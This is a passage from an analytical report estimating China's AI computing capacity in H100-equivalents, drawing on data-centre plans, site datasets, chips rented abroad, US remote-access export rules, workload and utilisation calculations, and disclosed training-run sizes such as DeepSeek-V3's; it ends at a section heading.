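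If Z.ai filled the site with 910Cs, the site would have roughly 360,000 to 510,000 H100e, three to four times the estimate for VNET's. But Tom's Hardware points out that China can build a 1 GW shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. The most advanced stable production line at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is already running at more than 93% of capacity, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

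The AI company DeepSeek is also reportedly planning a data centre of about 1 GW in Ulanqab. It could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which relays a Bloomberg report. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) puts the planned number of chips at 160,000 or more, all Huawei Ascend 950DTs. Both articles rely on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan.

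Those 160,000 chips would equal about 82,000 H100e, roughly Horinger's present size. They would need about 285 MW at the power per chip that Epoch AI projects for Horinger's Building 6, which would leave much of the gigawatt for later purchases. They would also make up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Plans for data centres in the deserts of Xinjiang and Qinghai are even less certain. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 39 projects. The plans listed more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, about 80,500 of them for a single site. Local governments approved the projects in the fourth quarter of 2024, before the United States allowed any H200 sales to China.

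Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg confirmed a data centre was under construction near Yiwu in Xinjiang. The documents show only that the companies wanted the chips, despite the headline. The Decoder notes that the documents contain no explanation of how the companies would get them. US officials doubted that China could obtain so many, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*.

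The 115,000 chips would equal a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate of all smuggled capacity. Adding them to that estimate would double-count any that were smuggled in, because the estimate should already include those.

In Inner Mongolia, projects already in operation account for only 7.46% of planned investment in computing, according to official data reported by the research firm Trivium China (2026). An estimate of computing capacity that included announced projects could therefore be many times too high.

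### Datasets of individual sites

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled the most detailed public dataset of individual systems up to early 2025. They included a system if it was at least 1% as fast as the world's fastest at the time it began operating. Automated searches covered more than 20,000 websites, and two Chinese-language analysts looked specifically for systems in China and Hong Kong. After removing planned systems, possible duplicates and doubtful cases, the researchers used 470 entries to compare countries.

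The dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. The United States had about 75% of the capacity in the dataset and China about 15%. China's share had been about 20% at the start of 2019 and 40% at the start of 2022, but the researchers were unsure whether that rise was real or resulted from poor coverage.

The 15% share is based on 16-bit speed. The Chinese systems had a combined 16-bit speed of 190 EFLOPS, equal to about 192,000 H100s. The same dataset lists only 110,000 H100e for China, because Pilz and colleagues divide the speed at the lowest precision each chip supports by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip that can't do 8-bit arithmetic therefore counts for half as much as it would at 16 bits. This reduces the American figure much less, from about 920,000 to 850,000, so China's share measured in H100e is at most 11%.

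To check their coverage of China, Pilz and colleagues compared their 16-bit totals with IDC's national estimates:

| End of year | Systems found (EFLOPS) | IDC's total (EFLOPS) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

Scaling up the capacity of the known sites by these percentages reproduces IDC's estimate, so it is not an independent check on the national total. The dataset also exaggerates recent growth because it covers a growing share of the systems. The capacity of the known sites rose 3.5-fold in 2024, while IDC's total rose by 74%.

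Much of the missing capacity belongs to the large internet companies. Public reports estimated that ByteDance had about 310,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation at the end of 2024, but Pilz and colleagues could locate only 8,000 of them. They identified two Tencent systems but not the chips or speed of either. Chinese announcements often omit the chip type or precision, or combine several campuses in one figure. Owners also have reasons for secrecy, since publicity has led to US sanctions and some of the chips may have been smuggled.

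Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese systems because websites cited in earlier research had disappeared or begun to serve malware. Epoch AI's public database of GPU clusters omits the names and links of Chinese entries and rounds their values to one significant figure. A system listed at 10,000 chips could have anywhere from 9,500 to just under 15,000. The rounding errors partly cancel in a national total, but outsiders can't match the entries to known sites or check for duplicates. The total is best treated as an approximate lower bound, because missing systems probably outweigh any double counting.

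Epoch AI last updated its clusters database in March 2026, according to *AI data centers*. Its newer satellite-based database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. Most of the newer database's sites are in the United States, so this percentage doesn't apply to China.

### How dispersed the capacity is

Ulanqab, Horinger and Zhangbei together have about 236,000 H100e, or 9% of the official total for September 2026. If Wuhu is about as large as Horinger, the four hold 12%. The rest must be in other large sites, in smaller ones, or in capacity that the government counts but operators haven't filled with chips.

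The government counts 52 facilities with more than 10,000 chips each, which implies a total of at least 520,000 chips. Ulanqab, Horinger and Zhangbei would together have about 486,000. Adding at least 10,000 for each of the other 49 raises the minimum to about 976,000. This higher figure assumes that the government's count includes all three sites, which it may not if it leaves out companies' private clusters.

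The 52 facilities can't all be as large as Horinger, because together they would have 4.2 million H100e, more than the official total of 2.62 million. The next table shows what share of the official total the 52 would hold at different average sizes for the other 49.

| Average size of the other 49 facilities | H100e in all 52 | Share of the official total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 H100e (10,000 H20s) | 310,000 | 12% |
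| 7,700 H100e (10,000 Ascend 910Cs) | 610,000 | 23% |
| 20,000 H100e | 1.22 million | 46% |
| 48,700 H100e | 2.62 million | 100% |

The last row would require the average facility to be 60% of Horinger's size. That seems too large, because even China Mobile's big cluster in Harbin has only about 7,000 H100e. If the average were 20,000 H100e, more than half of the official capacity would be in facilities with fewer than 10,000 chips. About 180 centres with just under 10,000 Ascend 910Cs each could hold that much capacity, and the National Data Administration's platform was monitoring 1,129 facilities in 2025.

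If the official total overstates usable capacity, China's computing power is less dispersed than this suggests. Adjusting for inflated ratings and for outdated or inactive chips lowers the total to 1.57 million H100e. The 52 large facilities would then hold 77% of it in the 20,000 case.

Inner Mongolia had 297 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by May 2026, about a seventh of the national total, according to China Daily. Of this, 273 EFLOPS was in the Horinger Data Center Cluster, a group of sites that includes parks in Hohhot and Ulanqab. Epoch AI's estimates for VNET's and Huawei's campuses that month add up to about 162 EFLOPS, or 59% of the cluster's official figure.

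Huawei's newer chips may be concentrated too. If Epoch AI is right about the chip types, these two campuses have about 265,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 29% of those sold by the end of March 2026. Older and weaker chips would then make up a larger share of the capacity elsewhere, and a developer would find those chips harder to combine for a large training run.

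## Computing capacity that Chinese companies use abroad

Chinese companies use roughly a million H100e in foreign data centres, much of it in Southeast Asia. A count of data centres in China leaves out this capacity. A developer in Beijing can train a model in Malaysia and release it at home, so the chips in China don't limit the size of Chinese models.

The foreign chips are often more powerful than those a Chinese company can legally import. Until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent any number of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as King (2026) points out in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

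Most of this capacity is probably rented, because Chinese companies can't avoid the controls by buying chips abroad. In June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in guidance that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even for use in other countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026).

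### The clusters behind ChinaTalk's estimate

ChinaTalk's median estimate is 1.03 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It assigned a range of possible sizes to each known cluster or group of data centres, simulated the total and applied a multiplier for undiscovered access.

Among the known clusters, the one that Oracle, an American cloud provider, runs for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, adds the most uncertainty to the total, because it is unclear how much of it is already running. ByteDance, which founded TikTok, is Oracle's largest customer, according to SemiAnalysis. The two companies' largest joint cluster in Southeast Asia, probably the one in Johor, could reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, like a B200, that would be 625,000 H100e, or 61% of ChinaTalk's median for all capacity abroad.

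ByteDance also gets Nvidia chips through a smaller provider, Aolani Cloud. ChinaTalk used a narrow range for INF Tech, another Chinese customer, because the number of chips is confirmed. It used wider ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia. For data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, it relied on tender documents and other reports.

In one better-documented deal, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington. Those chips equal about 37,500 H100e, less than 4% of ChinaTalk's median. Carnegie also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia on five- to seven-year contracts. A signed contract may therefore cover chips that are not yet installed.

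The multiplier for undiscovered access is hard to check. Indictments list quantities of smuggled chips, but renting was legal, so there are no indictments for it. None of the four major American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk what share of their capacity serves Chinese companies. ChinaTalk knows least about "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It has heard many accounts of Chinese customers asking neoclouds for capacity, but not how many neoclouds agreed.

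### Why another estimate reaches 9 million

King's range is much wider, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure adds up rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper figure is what remains after subtracting other known uses from the world's supply of chips:

1. Chip designers sold about 20 million H100e worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025.
2. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million.
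3. Subtracting the capacity that cloud providers set aside for leading American AI developers leaves about 11 million.
4. A closer look at Nvidia's remaining customers reduces this to about 9 million.

The 9 million is thus an estimate of all the capacity available to rent. Chinese companies could use that much only if no one else rented any. ChinaTalk's median would be 11% of that capacity, and its interval would be 7–20%.

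The upper bound would fall to about 8 million if King used Epoch AI's world total from before Epoch corrected it in April for double-counted Oracle chips.

King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate, which is close to the lower end of ChinaTalk's interval. If ChinaTalk's known clusters also add up to about 670,000, ChinaTalk must have multiplied that total by about 1.5 to get its median. The two estimates are not independent, because both rely on public reports of the same large deals.

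### Capacity in the United States and forecasts for 2027

American data centres provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips, according to an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, reported in Fortune's *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). Most of this is ByteDance's use, estimated at the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026 (range 10,000 to 200,000).

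At 2.5 H100e each, 60,000 chips equal 150,000 H100e. If these chips make up nearly all of the 13%, the worldwide total would be about 1.15 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's median. This agreement is weak evidence, because the range for ByteDance alone is 25,000 to 500,000 H100e.

Rogelberg also cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that Chinese investment in using American data centres will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. That seems too much for 60,000 chips. Tencent's Japanese deal works out to $80,000 per chip, and at that price $20 billion would pay for 250,000 chips, which is above the Center's range. SemiAnalysis may be counting the full value of multi-year contracts, or including American-owned data centres in other countries.

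The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, also puts remote access at about 1 million H100e in 2026, and expects it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews. The share of all computing capacity accessible to China would rise from 22% to 32%. SemiAnalysis expects slower growth, with large Chinese cloud companies leasing twice as much overseas data-centre capacity in 2029 as in 2026. The two forecasts may use different units, and a data centre of the same size holds more H100e when its chips are newer. The Institute for Progress made its forecast before the United States restricted remote access in November.

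| Source | Period | Capacity abroad (H100e) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 1.03 million (0.6–1.8 million) | Known clusters and a multiplier |
| King, lower bound | May 2026 | 670,000 | Reported rentals |
| King, upper bound | May 2026 | 9 million | All rentable capacity |
| Center for Technology and Statecraft | End of 2026 | About 1.15 million | Calculated from its estimate for the United States |
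| Institute for Progress | 2026 | About 1 million | Research group's estimate |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2027 | 2.8 million | Forecast made before the new rule |

A comparison between countries can count these chips twice. Oracle's chips in Johor belong to an American company, but they also count towards the capacity that Chinese companies can use. Including them in both countries' totals would overstate the combined total.

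### Whether companies can train large models abroad

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use their foreign capacity for large training runs, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader commented that latency shouldn't prevent training and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle. Neither gave evidence, but the reader's view of latency is more convincing.

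If all the chips in a training run are in one data centre in Johor, the data they exchange stay inside it, and its distance from Beijing hardly matters. Engineers in Beijing need only send instructions, upload the training data and download the finished model. Johor is roughly 4,500 km away, so a signal through optical fibre takes at least 45 milliseconds to get there and back, which is short enough for this work. Uploading the training data isn't a serious problem either. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens of text take up 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 13 hours.

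Distance is a much greater obstacle when a company splits one training run between China and Malaysia. With the usual method, the two sites would have to exchange updates for all the model's parameters after every training step, and a step normally takes seconds. For a model with a trillion parameters, 16-bit updates amount to 2 terabytes, which would take 27 minutes to send over the same connection. A company's foreign and Chinese chips therefore can't simply be added together to estimate the largest model it could train.

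Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In the summer of 2026, a White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of gaining access to restricted chips through an unnamed party in Thailand, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

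Restrictions on user data affect some kinds of work more than others. Much of the data for a language model's initial training is public web pages and computer code, which developers can collect outside China. Conversations with Chinese users are harder to move abroad, which could limit later training on them. The same restrictions could keep companies from serving Chinese users from Malaysia, even though a 45-millisecond delay would be acceptable for a chatbot.

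### The American rules in late 2026

For years, BIS didn't treat remote use of a chip as an export. It took this position in a 2009 opinion on cloud computing and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that wasn't allowed to buy them.

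The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exception. Its licensing threshold is low, at about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Tencent's Japanese deal is about 45 times as large. Chinese companies would need about 1,350 separate, unlinked data centres to obtain ChinaTalk's median of 1.03 million H100e while staying below the threshold at each one.

| Arrangement | Licence required because of a Chinese customer? |
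|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys advanced chips for its own site in a third country | Yes, already before the new rule |
| It rents more than about 760 H100s' worth in a third country | Yes, with 90 days for existing services |
| It rents less than that from unlinked data centres | No |
| It rents chips for a commercial recommender system | No |
| It rents chips in the United States | No |

The exemption for recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, could matter a great deal to ByteDance, but the same chips can also train language models. Morrison Foerster says the rule covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips. To enforce it, regulators would need to know what customers run on the chips.

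Being an American provider doesn't exempt Oracle from the remote-access requirement. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts American companies only from the separate licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) notes that this exemption requires monthly reporting.

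If 13% of the capacity is in the United States, the rule could affect at most about 890,000 H100e of ChinaTalk's median estimate. The actual loss may be much smaller, because BIS will review applications case by case and some of the chips may run exempt recommender systems. Data centres that continue existing services without a licence after mid-February 2027 "face future export restrictions", which would matter most to operators that want more American chips. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January and could still change it.

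BIS's authority developed around shipments of physical goods, and Stanciuc wrote in August that it was unclear whether the agency could regulate cloud services at all. The new rule partly avoids this problem by requiring licences for the chips that go into data centres. Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for the cloud rentals themselves. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins, but the Senate had not passed it by early August. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

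### What reports from cloud providers would reveal

In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, a practice known as "know your customer". ChinaTalk wants the government to adopt such a requirement. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would only let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, without requiring them to do so, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

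The November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to check whether their customers have Chinese owners. These checks could help companies decide whether they need a licence, but they won't produce a public total of the computing capacity that Chinese companies use abroad. Monthly reports on chips sent to Malaysia could help establish how many chips are in the country. To show how many of those chips Chinese companies rent, the reports would also have to name the data centres' customers.

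A more useful report would give each customer's ultimate parent company, the type and number of chips it rents, their location and the length of the contract. Adding up these reports would give a count of much of the capacity that ChinaTalk estimates with a multiplier. It would also show whether the Johor cluster already has hundreds of thousands of chips or is still mostly a plan. Usage records could help distinguish training from other work, since a large training run occupies thousands of connected chips for weeks, while demand from a chatbot's users rises and falls during the day.

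Even mandatory reports would miss some capacity. A Chinese company could rent through an intermediary that hides its ownership, and a foreign provider might not have to report to the US government. Some chips could also be counted twice if both an intermediary and the data centre reported them. If the government kept the results secret, outside researchers would still have to estimate the total from press reports and contracts.

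## Estimates from workloads and utilisation rates

Researchers can also estimate China's capacity from the work its AI services do. They estimate how many chips that work requires, then divide by the share of chips assumed to be in use. ChinaTalk published such an estimate the day after its chip count and reached the same total, 2.8 million H100e. But the work would occupy only about 271,000 H100e running around the clock, and the rest of the total depends on assumptions about idle chips.

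### From workloads to chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese inference needs 237,000 H100e running continuously.

| Workload | H100e running continuously |
|---|---|
| AI services for businesses | 50,000 |
| Surveillance, military and industrial systems | 45,000 |
| Recommender systems | 30,000 |
| About 300 million casual users | 1,000 |
| Everything else, including regular chatbot users and video generation | 111,000 |

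ChinaTalk bases its estimate for businesses on American data. OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At those minimums, they used 290 trillion tokens a year. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, so these customers would keep 41,000 H100e busy. It then guesses how much other American providers add and puts Chinese demand at 40% of the American total. It is least confident about its estimates for surveillance and military use, for which there is little public evidence.

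The figure for casual users looks too low. If 300 million people each used 1,000 tokens a day, they would need about 15,600 H100e at the rate ChinaTalk uses for businesses. Smaller models could explain part of the difference.

The remaining steps convert this work into a stock of chips:

1. ChinaTalk assumes that 55% of deployed inference chips are processing requests at any moment. Dividing 237,000 by 55% gives 431,000 H100e.
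2. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each provides 2,336 hours, so the work needs a pool of 128,000 H100e.
3. The two pools add up to about 558,000 H100e.
4. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are at work. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million H100e.

ChinaTalk based the training figure on the chip-hours DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, which it raised by half because it suspects underreporting. That figure equals about 71 runs of the adjusted size, spread over large and small developers, state bodies, and makers of video models and self-driving cars. Without the adjustment, the training pool would shrink by at most 43,000 H100e and the final total by 8%. The final total depends far more on the 20% used in the last step.

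### Counting idle time twice

ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all purchased chips that are doing anything at a given moment. That share excludes chips sitting idle overnight, but the 558,000 already includes them because dividing by 55% added them. The training pool also includes chips waiting between runs. Dividing by 20% therefore counts some idle time twice.

Dividing only the chips in use would count it once. These are the 237,000 chips used for inference and an average of 34,000 used for training (298 million chip-hours spread over the year).

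| Share of all chips at work | ChinaTalk's method | Idle time counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million H100e | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |
| 71.4% (official rate) | 0.8 million | 0.4 million |

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million thus implies that about 10% of the chips are working, the bottom of its own range of 10–30%.

The calculation would be sound if the 20% were the share of chips in service, but that is hard to believe, because four out of five chips would then be in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Even if the stock of purchased chips grew by 177% a year, as the official total did in the year to June 2026, a four-month delay before installation would leave only about 29% of them out of service.

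The last row of the table uses the official rate of 71.4% and gives 0.8 million H100e, well below the 1.37 million H100e of legally imported and domestic chips that ChinaTalk counted. The official rate measures occupied rack space, so it doesn't belong in this calculation.

### Chips in China and chips abroad

The chip count of 2.8 million includes about a million H100e in foreign data centres. It is unclear whether the workload estimate also includes chips abroad. ChinaTalk describes its result as the chips China has installed, but the estimate includes the workloads of companies such as ByteDance, which does some of its computing abroad.

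If the estimate covers only chips in China, the matching count is 1.8 million, and the two methods differ by a million. If it also covers chips rented abroad, then at ChinaTalk's 55% utilisation rate, the roughly one million H100e abroad would supply about 565,000 H100e of computing, more than twice what ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese companies use. Either Chinese companies do more computing than ChinaTalk estimates, or they rent fewer working chips than counted, or they hardly use many of the chips they rent.

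The two ChinaTalk analysts compared their results only after finishing, so neither adjusted his number to fit the other's. But if whole-fleet utilisation is between 10% and 30%, the workload method gives 1.9 to 5.6 million. That range covers almost all of the chip count's interval, so some agreement was likely even if both estimates were wrong.

### Checking the workload against token counts

The head of the National Data Administration said that China was using 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026 (Fujian provincial government, 2026). A ChinaTalk reader pointed out that this would imply 7.3 million H100e, about 30 times the estimate for inference.

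Most of this gap probably comes from ChinaTalk's assumption of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures DeepSeek disclosed for 24 hours of serving its models in February 2025. An average of 1,814 H800s handled 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. That is 17.8 million tokens per chip-hour, 22 times ChinaTalk's rate. For 342 billion of the input tokens, the system could reuse stored results, which takes much less computation.

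The official count doesn't specify which tokens it includes, so the number of chips it implies varies widely.

| What the 140 trillion tokens include | Tokens per H100e-hour | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, at ChinaTalk's rate | 0.8 million | 7.3 million |
| Output only, at DeepSeek's rate | 3.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Output and new input, at DeepSeek's rate | 10.0 million | 585,000 |
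| All tokens, at DeepSeek's rate | 17.8 million | 327,000 |

DeepSeek's figures cover all the chips assigned to serving users, including their idle time. ChinaTalk's comparable figure, which excludes recommender systems and surveillance, is about 295,000. The last two rows are one to two times that figure. Other companies may be less efficient than DeepSeek or run larger models, which would raise the number further. An underestimate of the workload could thus offset much of the double-counted idle time, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that its errors may have cancelled out.

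Official token figures are less useful for measuring growth. They start at just over one trillion a day in early 2025, but Baidu alone reported a trillion a day in August 2024, according to an earlier ChinaTalk article on idle chips. The first national figure must have left out a great deal, so part of the 140-fold increase probably comes from wider coverage.

Token use has kept rising since March. The National Bureau of Statistics put it at several hundred trillion tokens a day in July. The China Telecom Research Institute forecasts 100 quadrillion tokens for all of 2026, an average of 274 trillion a day (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*).

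### Four meanings of utilisation

CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026) calls the official 71.4% figure for June 2026 the "overall rack utilization rate". *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Yan, 2026) omits "rack" and doesn't define the rate, so readers could easily mistake it for the share of chips in use. The rate covers computing facilities in general, not just those with AI chips.

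Operators probably supply the underlying data themselves. For a national survey in 2025, Shanghai's economy and information technology commission told companies to report how much of their rack space was occupied and how many chips they had, and held them responsible for the accuracy of their answers.

A second kind of utilisation rate is the share of chips that an operator has allocated to customers or tasks. DeepSeek assigned an average of 227 eight-chip servers to inference, 82% of the peak of 278. At night it moved spare servers to research and training. By this measure, a chip rented for a month can count as fully used even if the customer runs it for only a week.

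The third rate, the share of time that chips spend computing, is the one needed for a workload estimate. ChinaTalk considers 40–70% plausible for deployed inference chips.

The fourth rate is the share of peak speed achieved, and CAICT found that 40–50% counts as good for a Chinese cluster during training. Dividing by this rate as well would count the lost speed twice, because measured tokens per chip-hour already reflect the chip's actual speed. ChinaTalk's 55% partly allows for time spent waiting for memory, so it may also count some of this loss twice.

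### Idle data centres in 2024 and 2025

The most specific evidence of idle AI chips comes from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, whose figures ChinaTalk summarised. In the first half of 2024, China's AI computing centres offered 1.7 billion card-hours (one card-hour is one chip available for one hour), and customers used 560 million, or about a third. This is equivalent to about 390,000 chips available around the clock, of which 128,000 were in use on average. IDC counted 2.7 million accelerators sold in 2024 alone, so TMTPost's figures cover only a small part of China's chips.

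Other reports gave lower rates. Four sources told Reuters in July 2025 that utilisation was around 20–30%. The story, carried by Malay Mail (2025), was about centres backed by local governments and didn't define utilisation. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused.

The utilisation rate of under 5% for privately held servers is less relevant because it refers to ordinary processors (CPUs). The Star's *Tech war* (2024) says this and attributes the figure to a state research centre. ChinaTalk's article gives the same 5% as a rate for private computing resources, without saying that it refers to CPUs.

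These low rates mostly describe public or speculative projects. Large internet companies were using their own chips heavily enough to want more, so ChinaTalk's estimate of 20% utilisation for the whole national stock is probably too low if it is based on reports of these rates.

Developers announced over 500 data-centre projects from late 2023 to early 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. Many buyers had no experience running AI clusters. An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, said that some "10,000-GPU clusters" consisted of chips scattered over several sites. Others had all their chips in one place but could not use them together to train a single model.

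Demand also changed in 2024, when many companies that had rushed to develop their own large models in 2023 gave up. Inference had not yet grown enough to use the spare chips. Sixth Tone blames DeepSeek's efficient models for the weak demand, but two thirds of the card-hours in TMTPost's figures were already unused in early 2024, months before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

The government responded by making new projects harder to start. Reuters found over 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. The state planning agency barred local governments from small computing projects and planned to require developers to have purchase agreements and meet a minimum utilisation rate.

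### Shortage and surplus in 2026

By mid-2026 large companies were short of chips. Tang Daosheng, who heads Tencent's cloud business, told the China Securities Journal (2026) that the supply of computing capacity was limiting growth in token use. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, because it couldn't buy enough GPUs. It spent 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

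Many weaker chips were still underused. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) attributes this to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. The problem persisted in November, when a Shanghai network executive said surplus and shortage existed at the same time (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*).

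Small centres can't easily relieve the shortage. CAICT says training a large general-purpose model takes a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips. A centre with around 100 PFLOPS, equal to about 100 H100s, is suitable for adapting or running models with roughly ten billion parameters.

Small centres that share a sales platform may still find few customers. The city of Wuxi's platform combined 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 centres but had sold only 24 million yuan of computing to 17 companies. At $2 per H800-hour, the rate DeepSeek used to calculate its costs, that would pay for about three weeks' use of the whole pool. The centres may also have sold capacity directly.

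Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) of SemiAnalysis reject the idea that China's data centres are empty. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, they mapped more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 GW and found that one large internet company leases a fifth of the national total. This is good evidence of demand for buildings and power, but a lease doesn't show whether the tenant has installed its chips or how heavily it uses them.

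### What a workload estimate can test

Workload estimates are most useful for setting a minimum on computing capacity. If ChinaTalk's workload figures are right, Chinese companies need at least 271,000 H100e even with every chip busy all the time, and about 558,000 with normal idle time. All the main estimates of the national stock are far above these figures, so this method can't determine which of them is right.

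Dividing a workload estimate by a chip count from another source gives a rough measure of how heavily the chips are used. ChinaTalk's estimate of 271,000 H100e would occupy 15% of the 1.8 million H100e in China, or 10% of the 2.8 million if chips abroad are included. Such low rates are hard to reconcile with Tencent's shortage, unless most of the idle chips are of little use to large companies or ChinaTalk has underestimated the work.

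The method is weakest for forecasts. ChinaTalk calculated that fivefold growth in inference would require 11 million H100e by the end of 2026, but it assumed whole-fleet utilisation would stay at 20%. The existing 2.8 million H100e could do five times the inference if 44% of them were working, provided they were suitable. More efficient models would reduce the number needed further.

The most useful new data would be operators' reports of the card-hours available and used for each chip model. Researchers could then replace the assumed 20% utilisation rate with a measured one, and see whether the idle chips are old A100s in small centres or newer chips that could train a large model.

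## The largest AI training runs documented by their developers

The largest recent Chinese training runs that outsiders can calculate from developers' own figures are those of Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which each took about 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 probably took about twice as much, but the amount of text in its training data is unknown. Epoch AI estimates that the American model Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 20 times the estimate for K3.

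### Two ways to calculate the size of a run

Researchers can work out the size of a run from the model and its training data:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Running the model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares a token with earlier ones. Attention takes more operations as texts get longer, so the formula is least accurate for models trained on very long documents.

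The other way starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and their utilisation.

When a developer discloses enough for both calculations, each can be used to check the other. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is still the clearest Chinese example. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

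DeepSeek also disclosed how long its Nvidia H800 chips worked.

| Stage | H800-hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns from the 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 |
| Post-training, which prepares it for users | 5,000 |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** |

The H800's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations per second, which over 2.788 million GPU-hours comes to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The run therefore achieved about 33% of that peak, or 35% counting only the pre-training hours. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, so the run achieved only about 17% of the 8-bit peak.

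Utilisation of a third of the 16-bit peak is believable. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu's 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, assumes 15–35% for pre-training on H800s. But this check can't rule out moderate underreporting of the hours, because raising them by half, as ChinaTalk did, would lower utilisation to 22%, which is also within that range.

The hours cover only the official training of V3, not the earlier research and trial runs that tested designs and data. Post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, equivalent to about two and a half hours on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. V3 also learned from one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models in that stage, and the 5,000 chip-hours are very unlikely to include that model's own training. The report's cost of $5.6 million is the disclosed chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

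### Disclosed runs up to December 2026

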